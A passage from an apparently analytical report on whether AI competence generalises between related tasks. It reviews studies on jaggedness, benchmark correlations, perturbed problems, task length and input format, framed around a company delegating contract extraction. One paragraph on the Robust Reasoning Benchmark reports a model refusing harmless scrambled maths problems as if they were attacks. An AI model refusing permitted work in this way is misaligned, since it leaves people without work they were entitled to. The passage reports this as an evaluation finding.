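Dreyfuss and Raux had predicted such all-or-nothing choices. In their theoretical model, someone who sees the AI beat people at hard questions infers that it has high ability and must beat them at easy ones too. But more than half of the participants split the work correctly even with the humanlike AI. Many people can therefore learn an unfamiliar pattern from enough feedback. Giving the AI everything also reduced the score by only 1.2 right answers out of 20 on average in this case.

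The contract company may be less likely to be misled by this shortcut than a company that had started with a harder task. Extracting payment terms is easy for people, so a pass should not persuade many managers that the system can give business advice. They may still check its work on termination clauses and emails too little, because those look no harder. If the system had first given shrewd advice on whether to sign, copying out a payment term would seem easy by comparison, and the company might not check it.

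The same habit can make people give up on a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by a parenting chatbot. The answers were equally useless, but some were easier to see as something a person might misunderstand. For example, someone who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install it, which is the more understandable mistake, or on baby food, which is the stranger one. After seeing the stranger kind of mistake, 39% of participants chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% after the more understandable kind.

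Strange mistakes have the advantage of being easy for an overseer to spot. If the system gave a supplier's phone number as the payment term, the accounts department would notice at once, but it might never notice a term of 30 days instead of 45.

### Two tasks from the same job

Organisations often hand over work by job. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier" in this context, for the uneven boundary between tasks where AI helps people and tasks where it makes their work worse, even when the tasks look equally hard. The study, first released as a working paper in 2023, involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and the version of GPT-4 available in April of that year.

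About half of the consultants worked through 18 small tasks for launching a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing up the market and writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12% more of the tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced better answers, according to human graders. The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential, using a spreadsheet and interviews with staff. The interviews contained details that changed the answer, although the spreadsheet looked complete. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had some training in how to use it.

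Both sets of tasks came from the consultants' normal work, and the designers meant them to be comparably complex. So a manager could not have predicted from the job or the apparent difficulty where GPT-4 would help. However, the designers built the brand task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, and tested it several times to make sure. The experiment proves that one job can include both a task GPT-4 helps with and a comparably complex one it gets wrong, but not that such pairs are common. Current models are far better than GPT-4 and may well solve the brand task.

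The experiment does not directly test misplaced generalisation either, because each consultant worked on only one of the two sets. Nobody saw GPT-4 do well on the shoe tasks and then trusted it with the brands. The consultants who went wrong may have relied on their general impression of AI, or not checked GPT-4's work closely enough.

Checking may also have been harder than it looked. Graders who did not know the right recommendation scored each answer for clarity and persuasiveness. On a ten-point scale, consultants without AI averaged 5.9, those with GPT-4 averaged 6.9, and those with GPT-4 and training averaged 7.3. Using the AI raised the scores of both right and wrong recommendations. A partner who judged the reports by how well they were argued would have preferred those from the groups that were wrong more often. The same could happen with advice on whether to sign a contract. It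 is much less likely with payment terms, because the lawyer can check them against the text.

Most of this evidence involves models from 2022 and 2023. People have used AI a great deal since then, but that may not have made them much better at predicting what it will do. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf in problems about risk, waiting for money, sharing and strategy. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also expected it to choose much as they would. Participants with more experience of AI were no more accurate.

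These were matters of preference with no right answer, so they are more like the email than the extraction. A manager who would never offer a supplier a concession may assume that the system wouldn't either. Researchers can make a similar mistake about ability. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), when a language model's answers resemble people's, researchers may expect its performance to carry over to related tasks as a person's would.

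### How well the inference works for people

In one small test, people were better at predicting whether another person would get the next question right than whether an AI would. Vafa and colleagues repeated their survey with chemistry questions and logic puzzles, without telling respondents whether an answer came from a person or an AI. When respondents were confident that the next answer would be right, they were correct more often if it came from a person than if it came from an AI, at the same level of confidence. The test used 585 pairs of questions and answers from only 15 people.

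Medical schools have studied the question for much longer, because they need to know whether a student who diagnoses one patient correctly will do so with the next. *Clinical Reasoning*, a review of how to teach and assess diagnosis, reports that the field's most reproducible result is that performance depends heavily on the particular case. Doing well on a problem in one specialty is a poor predictor of doing well in another. Performance is inconsistent even between cases with the same diagnosis, which are about as alike in subject, difficulty and job as two tasks can be.

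*Effectiveness of SNAPPS for improving clinical reasoning in postgraduates*, a trial of a method for presenting cases, puts the typical correlation between performance on two cases at 0.1 to 0.3, so someone's result on one case explains between 1% and 9% of the variation in results on another. An examiner can make up for this by using more cases. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an average score that correlates at 0.8 with the average on another set of the same size requires about 10 cases if the correlation between single cases is 0.3, and 36 if it is 0.1.

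Doctors can be trustworthy with a new patient even if their results on different cases are weakly correlated. A correlation measures whether the people who do better on one case also do better on the next, not how well they do overall. Suppose 95% of qualified doctors would solve each of two cases, and success on one had no connection with success on the other. The correlation would be zero, but a doctor who solved the first case would still have a 95% chance of solving the second. That estimate would be based entirely on what qualified doctors can do, because passing the first case wouldn't change it.

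Similarly, 60 clean contracts probably add only a little to what the company already knows about people with the paralegal's training. With an AI system, the company has to rely much more on the 60 contracts, unless it also knows which abilities tend to go together in such systems.

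## Uneven ability profiles and the evidence for a general ability

The third premise, that ability carries over between near tasks, depends on which abilities go together in AI systems. The research on this seems to conflict. Studies of jaggedness describe models that do expert work in one area and fail at simple tasks in another. Studies of benchmark scores find that models that beat their rivals on one test usually beat them on others, as if models differed mainly in a single general ability. Both findings hold up fairly well, but the second is much weaker support for delegation than it seems.

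### Measuring jaggedness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed a way to put a number on jaggedness. The authors, all at Google DeepMind, compare a model with people on a range of tasks. For each task they take the model's score x, the human average μ and the human standard deviation σ, and calculate

z = (x − μ)/σ

They then clip the z-scores at a limit, for example 3, so that any score above 3 counts as 3 and any below −3 counts as −3. This limits the effect of any one extreme result. The clipped scores make up the model's jaggedness profile. Unlike the ability profiles in some capability maps, this profile doesn't use the tasks' demand levels. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the clipped scores. With a limit of 3, it ranges from 0, for a model that beats or trails people by the same margin on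 every task, to 3.

The worked example uses AIME 2025, a mathematics competition marked out of 15, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The human average is 6.24 points on AIME 2025, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1, with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points.

| Model | Mathematics | z | Visual reasoning | z | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
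| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores. The newer model improved on both tests, but its index is lower because it gained more in visual reasoning, where the older model was weak.

Two tasks are too few to prove much, and Morris and colleagues use the example only to illustrate the method. If we add a third task on which both models score −3, the indices become 2.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.19 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer model now looks more jagged.

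The indices also depend on the choice of human baseline. The mathematics average comes from competition entrants, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts. Most adults would score far lower, so if the models were compared with ordinary adults, both would probably reach the maximum score of 3 in mathematics, and their indices would then be 2.01 and 1.26.

The index also doesn't measure reliability. A model that answered every question on both tests correctly would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57. The second is lower because the average person is already closer to a perfect score on the puzzles. The model's index would be 0.47, while a model that did equally badly on both tests would have an index of 0.

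The profile is therefore more useful to an overseer than the index. The contract company needs to know whether the system is weak at German, and it can't learn that from a single figure for overall spread. Morris and colleagues also point out that tools such as calculators and search engines can change the results, so it may be better to measure the whole system than the model alone. For the company, that system includes the software that turns PDFs into text.

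### Unevenness in current models

Both Gemini models are out of date, but newer models are uneven too. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model that was available by early September 2026, OpenAI reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can explore an unfamiliar environment and work out what to do. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models independently, reported that the same model had completed only 33.2% of the tasks in GDP.pdf, though this was the best result of any model.

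GDP.pdf is much closer to the contract company's work than the mathematics is. Models answer questions about 100 professional documents, totaling 4,592 pages, and have to combine evidence from text, tables, footnotes and exclusions. A model gets credit for a task only if it meets all the graders' criteria for that task. There are 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per document. If each document has one task, a model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would complete about a third of the tasks. A model that scores 33.2% could therefore get most details right and still fall well short of what the company needs for unreviewed extraction.

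Models also differ in how often they give a wrong answer when they don't give the right one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual knowledge across subjects such as law, health and business. It reports accuracy and a "hallucination rate". The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model did not get right, and is the share of these that it answered wrongly, as opposed to partially or not at all. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

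The remaining figures can be calculated from the benchmark's net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1's net score was 46, so it answered about 68% of all questions correctly and 22% wrongly, which means it gave wrong answers to roughly two-thirds of the questions it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score was 54, which implies that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. An overseer who looked only at accuracy would prefer Claude Fable 5.1, even though it made more than four times as many errors.

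Whether a model guesses depends partly on propensity, since it may be able to tell that it doesn't know and answer anyway. Guessing is one of the gap-filling habits that the check on the 60 contracts could have missed.

A new version of a model can also improve at one task and get worse at another. On September 9, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%. On long office tasks, the analysis improved but the presentation got worse, and GPT-5.6 Sol still led all other models on presentation. A company that had approved GPT-5.6 Sol for client reports because its reports looked right would need to check again after the upgrade.

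Performance also depends on the form of the input. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave ten models three psychological tests: completing patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. On all three, the models did better with text than with images. In one version of the box search, GPT-5 scored 0.631 out of 1 from images alone and 0.989 with an added text description, although the text contained no new information. People did about equally well on the box search in both forms.

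Haznitrama and colleagues also compared which parts of the tests were hard for models and for people. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the pattern of difficulty matched people's about as closely as people's patterns matched each other. The other eight models showed no such match or tended to have trouble with the parts people found easier. The comparison used only 11 people, and all ten models are now old. Still, it suggests that if the lawyer's 60 contracts were digital text, scanned contracts are a separate neighbouring task.

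Some popular examples of jaggedness are less relevant because they compare different systems. ScienceBlog contrasts near-perfect scores on a coding benchmark with robots that complete only about 12% of household tasks. A robot's failures at household tasks don't show whether a language model that reads English contracts can read German ones.

### Where the unevenness comes from

One proposed cause of uneven abilities is that developers train models hardest on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and code. Morris and colleagues suggest that this training may make abilities more uneven by pushing models towards specific goals, and that fine-tuning on examples may do the same. They also suggest that a different mix of early training data may make abilities more even. These are still hypotheses. A direct test would be to train a large model with and without rewards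 for checkable results and compare the two ability profiles.

There is some indirect evidence that specialised training matters. *ReLE* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 304 models on tasks in Chinese. Models specialised for agent work averaged 74.8 on using software tools, compared with 62.4 for commercial general-purpose models, although the two groups' overall averages were almost the same. Fang and colleagues attribute most of the tool-use gap to format. The specialised models had trained on the same command format as the tests, while the general models lost marks for wordy answers or for not using the required format. Training did produce the gap, but much of it may not reflect a difference in ability.

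Scoring rules better explain guessing in particular. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that benchmarks reward guessing by giving credit for right answers and no penalty for wrong ones. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being right, and a right answer earns one point. If wrong answers aren't penalized, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and admitting ignorance earns none. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing loses 0.8 points on average. This shows a clear incentive to guess, but not how much of any model's guessing comes from it.

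Gaps in knowledge may also explain uneven ability. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) explains mathematically how a model can be accurate on average and still have areas of high error that users struggle to detect. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) treats training as a limited budget of updates. It proves that, under its assumptions, concentrating the budget on some capabilities guarantees a minimum level of inequality in the gains. In this account, improving one capability also comes at the expense of others unless they share structure. That exception is crucial for the contract company because reading English and German contracts may share a great deal, though the proof doesn't establish how much.

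The best experimental evidence comes from very small networks. Tsiokos (2026) trained them on an artificial game in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* In each round, the network saw a board with four weights, each placed in one of five slots, and had to give the probabilities for the category of the next board. Those probabilities depended only on a hidden switch, which a high total in slot 1 turned on and a low total turned off. After training, the network had mostly learned what its own task needed. A simple classifier could read the slot 1 total from the network's internal state 97–98% of the time, but could read the totals for the other four slots only 5–10% of the time.

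The network's predictions were nearly perfect on average, but on some sequences Tsiokos specially constructed, they were as wrong as if the network had the switch in the wrong position. Uneven learning explains only part of this, because some failures remained even when Tsiokos supplied the exact totals. If large models learn in a similar way, one trained to find the number of days in a payment clause might be poor at finding when those days start, even though both are in the same sentence. Tsiokos leaves tests of larger systems to future work.

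### Evidence for a general ability

The case for a general ability starts from how models rank on different benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated rank correlations between 17 benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73. For benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, it was 0.79, and for benchmarks in different categories it was 0.68. (Epoch AI's notes on its method give these last two figures in the opposite order, apparently by mistake.)

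A model's rank on a coding test predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test. The individual correlations are imprecise because some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common. Ranking five models at random would produce a correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time. But a median correlation of 0.73 across 136 pairs is too high to be due to chance.

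Other researchers have asked how many dimensions it takes to describe the differences between models. The usual method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one component explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues used a related method on 156 models and ten benchmarks, and found that a single factor explained 75%. According to Krakauer, the figure for human intelligence tests is typically 40–60%, so by this measure AI models are less specialised than people.

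Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a lower figure, about half, for a larger and more varied set of benchmarks. It also describes a second component, "Claudiness", of borderline statistical significance. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively weak at vision and very advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the name, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models.

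The post offers two explanations for the main component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves them all. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but customers want all of them and developers have the money to provide them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Claudiness matches Anthropic's focus on agentic coding, and suggests that heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence.

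In a deep world, good results on public benchmarks are a reason to expect good results on the company's own contracts. In a contingent world, they may show only that developers worked on those benchmarks, and few developers will have worked on German supplier contracts. Fang and colleagues found that 41% of their models did well on standard benchmarks, averaging 73.2 on one of them, but averaged only 48.5 on niche professional tasks. They call this overfitting, though the niche tasks may simply be harder.

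Their study also has the strongest evidence against a dominant general ability. The average correlation between 22 areas of ability was only 0.26. Professional fields such as medicine, finance and law correlated at 0.54–0.61 with each other, but at only 0.26 with reasoning and general language. Fang and colleagues conclude that modern models are highly specialised. They also cite the finding that changing the weights on different abilities moved a model's overall rank by 11.4 places on average. This is weaker evidence, since 11 places out of 304 is a small move for most purposes.

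Their correlations are much lower than Epoch AI's. It is hard to say why, because the two groups used different languages, tests, models and types of correlation. The choice of models is probably one reason, since it strongly affects the size of a correlation.

### How age and size raise correlations

Consider six invented models, three old and three new:

| Model | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
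| Old 1 | 20 | 30 |
| Old 2 | 25 | 25 |
| Old 3 | 30 | 20 |
| New 1 | 80 | 90 |
| New 2 | 85 | 85 |
| New 3 | 90 | 80 |

Within each generation, models that are better at A are worse at B, with a correlation of −1. Across all six models, the ordinary correlation is 0.96, because the new models beat the old ones at everything. A company that relied on the 0.96 to choose among the three new models would expect the best one at A to also be the best at B, when it is actually the worst.

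Epoch AI warns that the range of models in its own data affects how closely benchmark rankings agree. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models so far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Another includes only models released since December 2024, so their rankings can differ more from test to test.

Krakauer tried to remove the effect of age by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model lay above or below it. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the main component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. Age therefore explains part of the correlation in this sample, but far from all of it.

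Model size could account for much of the rest, because developers release small models alongside large ones. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such analyses is often a proxy for model size. Human testing has no equivalent, so the standard methods don't allow for it. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores. It fitted the data better than the usual factor model, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method that does not separate ability from measurement error.

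After Krakauer removed the general component, most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign that the general component hides specialised abilities. The average is weak evidence for this, because the component gives the five benchmarks nearly equal weight. What remains must therefore add up to about zero for each model, and this alone pushes the average correlation to around −0.25. The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative: hard mathematics with advanced science questions, and simple arithmetic problems with writing code.

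### From ranking models to predicting one model

Even a perfect correlation would not show that success carries over from one task to another. Take four invented models that attempt two tasks:

| Model | Success on task A | Success on task B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5% |
| 2 | 70% | 10% |
| 3 | 80% | 15% |
| 4 | 90% | 20% |

The correlation is exactly 1, and a single dimension explains all the differences between the models, but the best model still fails B four times in five. An overseer can use the correlation to predict that model 4 will beat model 3 at both tasks, but not how often model 4 will succeed at B. An overseer who has watched model 4 succeed at A needs that success rate to decide whether to give it B.

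The same example shows that a strong general ability and strong jaggedness can coexist. Suppose people average 75% on both tasks, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Model 4's z-scores are 1 on A and, after clipping, −3 on B, so its jaggedness index is 2. Model 1's are −1 and −3, so its index is 1. The models improve together on both tasks, but all of them stay far worse than people at B. Both patterns can hold because correlations between benchmarks depend on how models differ from each other, while jaggedness depends on how they differ from people. In one study, Haznitrama and colleagues found a single dominant factor across standard benchmarks and also found that most of the models they tested had a pattern of difficulty unlike the human one.

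Jaggedness is one reason a pass might not carry over to another task, but a difference in difficulty is enough, since even a general ability would not make the two tasks equally hard. In the standard testing model from earlier, with a steepness of 1, a system whose ability is 4.6 units above a task's difficulty succeeds 99% of the time. On a task five units harder, the same system succeeds 40% of the time.

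Conversely, models can do well on both tasks even when the correlation between their scores is low, as with the doctors. Suppose four models score 96%, 97%, 98% and 99% on A and, in the same order, 98%, 99%, 96% and 97% on B. The correlation is −0.6, yet every model scores at least 96% on B.

A correlation between two tasks helps an overseer predict a model's score when the overseer also knows how other models scored on both. In the table of four models, each model's success rate on B is half its rate on A, minus 25 percentage points. A fifth model that scored 84% on A should score about 17% on B if it follows the same pattern. Capability maps build on this idea. The contract company could apply it to German payment terms only if somebody had tested several models on both English and German contracts.

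Its 60 clean contracts would also be a poor basis for such a prediction. If most current models would pass the same check, passing it is weak evidence of where this system ranks among them. A harder test that separated the models would give more evidence about general ability but less about payment terms.

### Whether jaggedness is passing

Morris and colleagues consider the possibility that jaggedness belongs only to the current stage of AI, and that a sufficiently advanced system could teach itself whatever it was bad at. Recent progress gives this view some support. *Current Limitations of LLMs*, a forum post, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored under 10% on ARC-AGI-3. By early September, OpenAI had a model that scored 99.9%. An overseer who had ruled out a class of tasks in July because of that weakness would have been wrong within about two months.

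But developers are most likely to fix well-known weaknesses, so how quickly those disappear may be a poor guide to obscure ones. The same model that finished ARC-AGI-3 completed only a third of the GDP.pdf tasks and was worse than its predecessor at presentation. Krakauer found signs that models were becoming more specialised. The main component explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024 but only 64% among those released after September 2024. The first group had eight models and the second had four, though, so the difference could easily be noise.

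Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last. They add that it would be worth measuring even if superintelligent systems eventually turned out smooth, because people have to use the uneven ones safely in the meantime. Even a system that is smooth on a human scale may not be reliable enough to do every task without review. Suppose a future system gets 99.5% of payment terms and 98% of termination clauses right, and people get 95% of both. The system would look impressive and quite even. But with the costs assumed earlier, the company should stop reviewing work only if the error rate is below about 0.85%. It could therefore stop checking the payment terms but would have to keep checking the termination clauses.

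## Where success on one task failed to carry over to a similar one

An overseer can directly measure how often a model that succeeds at one task will succeed at the next by giving the same model both tasks. Correlations across models don't provide this information. Researchers have often run this test by changing one thing about a task and running it again. Some models scored as well as before, while others lost half their score or more. The size of the drop depended largely on what had changed.

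### New names, numbers and wording

The mildest change keeps a problem's structure and replaces its details. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, 1,000 pairs of grade-school mathematics problems, each with an original and a version with different names and numbers. When reasoning in words, the model solved 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the altered versions.

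In Kutakh's counts, the model solved 979 originals and then failed the altered version of 18 of them, so 98.2% of passes carried over, which is the figure an overseer needs after seeing a pass. When the model failed the original, it solved the altered version only 5 times in 21. Success on the original was therefore good evidence about the altered version, but an error rate of 1.8% is still about twice the 0.85% at which the contract company could stop reviewing extraction.

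The 1,000 pairs also provide less evidence than 1,000 independent pairs would, because they come from a collection built on only 100 original problems. Each original appears in about ten pairs, much as the contracts from six suppliers share six templates.

Older models lost more. Kutakh reports that the 2024 study that created the altered problems found drops of up to 15% from new names and numbers, and up to 65% from an added clause that looked relevant but wasn't. Claude Haiku 4.5 was not a leading model even when Kutakh tested it, so today's best models probably lose very little from new names and numbers.

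*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) added sentences containing irrelevant numbers to mathematics problems. Commercial models' accuracy fell by 3–4% on grade-school problems and 5–10% on competition problems. The accuracy of a small model specialised in mathematics fell from 94.1% to 67.3%. Contracts also contain many irrelevant numbers, such as interest rates and notice periods. The lawyer's 60 contracts presumably did too, so her check has already covered this risk for payment terms.

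*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested a wider range of changes on four models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Golsefid turned 100 grade-school problems into 4,473 variants of increasing severity and recorded the level at which each model's accuracy fell below 80% of its normal value. The stronger models handled rewording and layout changes well, but all four fell below that threshold when the prompt contained conflicting instructions. They also did badly on questions with an impossible premise, where they calculated an answer instead of pointing out the problem. They were much better at detecting when essential information was missing.

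All four models are old, but current models still differ widely in how often they guess at facts they haven't learned, so some may well have the same weakness with impossible premises.

### When the usual method no longer works

A small change in a problem's wording can require a different method to solve it. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 PhD students rewrite 279 hard competition problems twice, with as few edits as possible. The original method still worked for one version but not the other.

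In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The probability that those three sit in a row is 1/12. In the altered version, the three also speak in a set order, and each must sit next to whoever speaks next. This lowers the probability to 1/36, because only two of the six possible speaking orders work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the altered version in half of 20 attempts, and some of its wrong answers repeated the reasoning for the original problem.

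| Model | Original | Original method still works | Original method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The two strongest models' scores barely fell on altered problems that the original method still solved, but fell about 15 points on those that required a new method. Part of the larger drop occurred because those problems also need more advanced mathematics. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed eight of them to memorisation, meaning that the model kept the old assumptions or applied the old technique without checking that it fitted. That 40% share is only a rough estimate because the sample is so small.

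These models are also old, but Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (*The Riddle Riddle*, 2026) found a similar failure in nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took 30 popular riddles and removed the trick from each. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the only explanation needed is that Monday comes three days after Friday.

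The models solved 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 people tested solved 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. About nine in ten of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from inventing a trick that wasn't there.

Fascendini and colleagues tested for memorisation by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is the worst case for an overseer, because the reason the model passed the first task is also a reason to expect it to fail the second.

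None of the nine models used extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, and that probably affected the results. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 earlier models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but did well below people on the variants. Prompts that made the models think in a structured way narrowed the gap but didn't close it. So the failure was still common in early 2026 among models that answered quickly, but it may be much rarer in current models that reason first.

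The nearest equivalent in a contract is a standard clause with an unusual exception. For example, a clause might read like hundreds of others that allow 30 days, except that the 30 days start only when the company resells the goods. A system might report the usual meaning, and a sample of 60 could easily include no such clause.

### Longer tasks and more steps

METR compares tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) assumes that the odds of failure rise by a constant factor each time task length doubles. For METR's own set of software and research tasks, that factor averages about 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon should then succeed at 65% of one-hour tasks, 86% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

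If the same factor held for a very reliable system, an error rate of 0.8% would become about 1.5% on tasks twice as long. That would raise the contract system's error rate from just below the company's threshold for unreviewed work to well above it. However, the factor comes mostly from software tasks that models often fail, so it may not hold for clerical work at such low error rates.

Two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates with new results, gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them and always failed at another third.

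Newer models can handle much longer tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that success on software tasks of at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025. METR (2026) estimates Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, though the 95% interval runs from under 2 hours to over 20. By May 2026, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. An overseer who saw a model fail at a two-hour job in 2024 should not assume that a current model would fail too.

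A task's length matters mainly when it adds steps that all have to go right. The UK AI Security Institute found that models could retrieve the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to design the whole plasmid. For example, they sometimes joined the sequences in the wrong order. The institute's report covers models released up to October 2025, so newer ones may do better.

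Longer material lowers accuracy less when it adds few steps to the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects that the drop is fairly small because a question about a long video takes about as many steps as one about a short video. Finding a payment term in a long contract may be similar if one clause contains the whole answer. It takes more steps if the clause refers to a definition in a schedule that a later amendment has changed.

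A user can also add steps by asking for several things at once. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) put several unrelated mathematics problems in one prompt and scored only the last answer. All five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did worse as the number of problems grew. GPT-5.4 and the two other proprietary models held up better. This matters for the contract company because adding termination clauses to its existing prompt would also change the task the lawyer checked.

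### Another language, layout or kind of input

In their main experiment, Golikov and colleagues changed only how competition problems looked on the page, using 13 transformations such as reversing the order of words or writing the text in a zigzag. They told the models how to undo each one. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, but two of the open-weight models lost 47% and 53%.

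Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to process the text. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook the scrambled problems for attacks. An overseer loses time to a refusal but can't overlook it, so it is much safer than a wrong answer.

Small differences in layout also mattered. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of one year's problems when the text snaked along the rows of a grid, but only 65% when it snaked down the columns. No supplier writes contracts like this, but many put payment schedules in tables, and software that converts a PDF to text can scramble the columns.

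Moving from text to images has caused larger losses. In early 2025, METR estimated that time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks. Bad mouse control was one likely cause. The paper introducing the OSWorld benchmark attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate clicks. The gap has since shrunk. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that the best score on OSWorld rose from about 12% to 66.3%, within about 6 points of human performance.

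According to Stanford HAI, the best model read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people, even though an AI system had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These two results may come from different models. GPT-5's lower scores on the box search when it had only images are better evidence that success may not carry over, because the same model did the same task in both forms.

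How well a model's ability carries over between languages depends heavily on the language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) scores models on how well they preserve meaning when translating text through a sequence of languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 91.0 on sequences of widely used languages, including Central European ones, and 75.4 on sequences of African and South American languages, where the next best model scored only 43.7.

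In *M-GATE* (2026), a test of translation and grammar, average translation scores across the models tested rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for languages with little training text and from 0.82 to 0.85 for widely used languages, so the gap is narrowing. The best recent models reached about 0.74 on the languages with little training text.

### Explaining a concept and using it

People who can explain a concept can usually use it, so teachers often accept a good explanation as proof of understanding. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether a good explanation is also proof of understanding in language models. They argue that people misunderstand a concept in only a few typical ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule those out. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will say so when asked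 to define one. But a model that misunderstands haikus in a way people typically don't could pass the same questions.

Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and got 94.2% of the definitions right. They then had to recognise examples of the concepts, produce new ones and edit existing ones. Even when they had defined a concept correctly, they failed about 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They got about 27% of the recognition questions wrong, which the paper reports as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that guessing would score 1.

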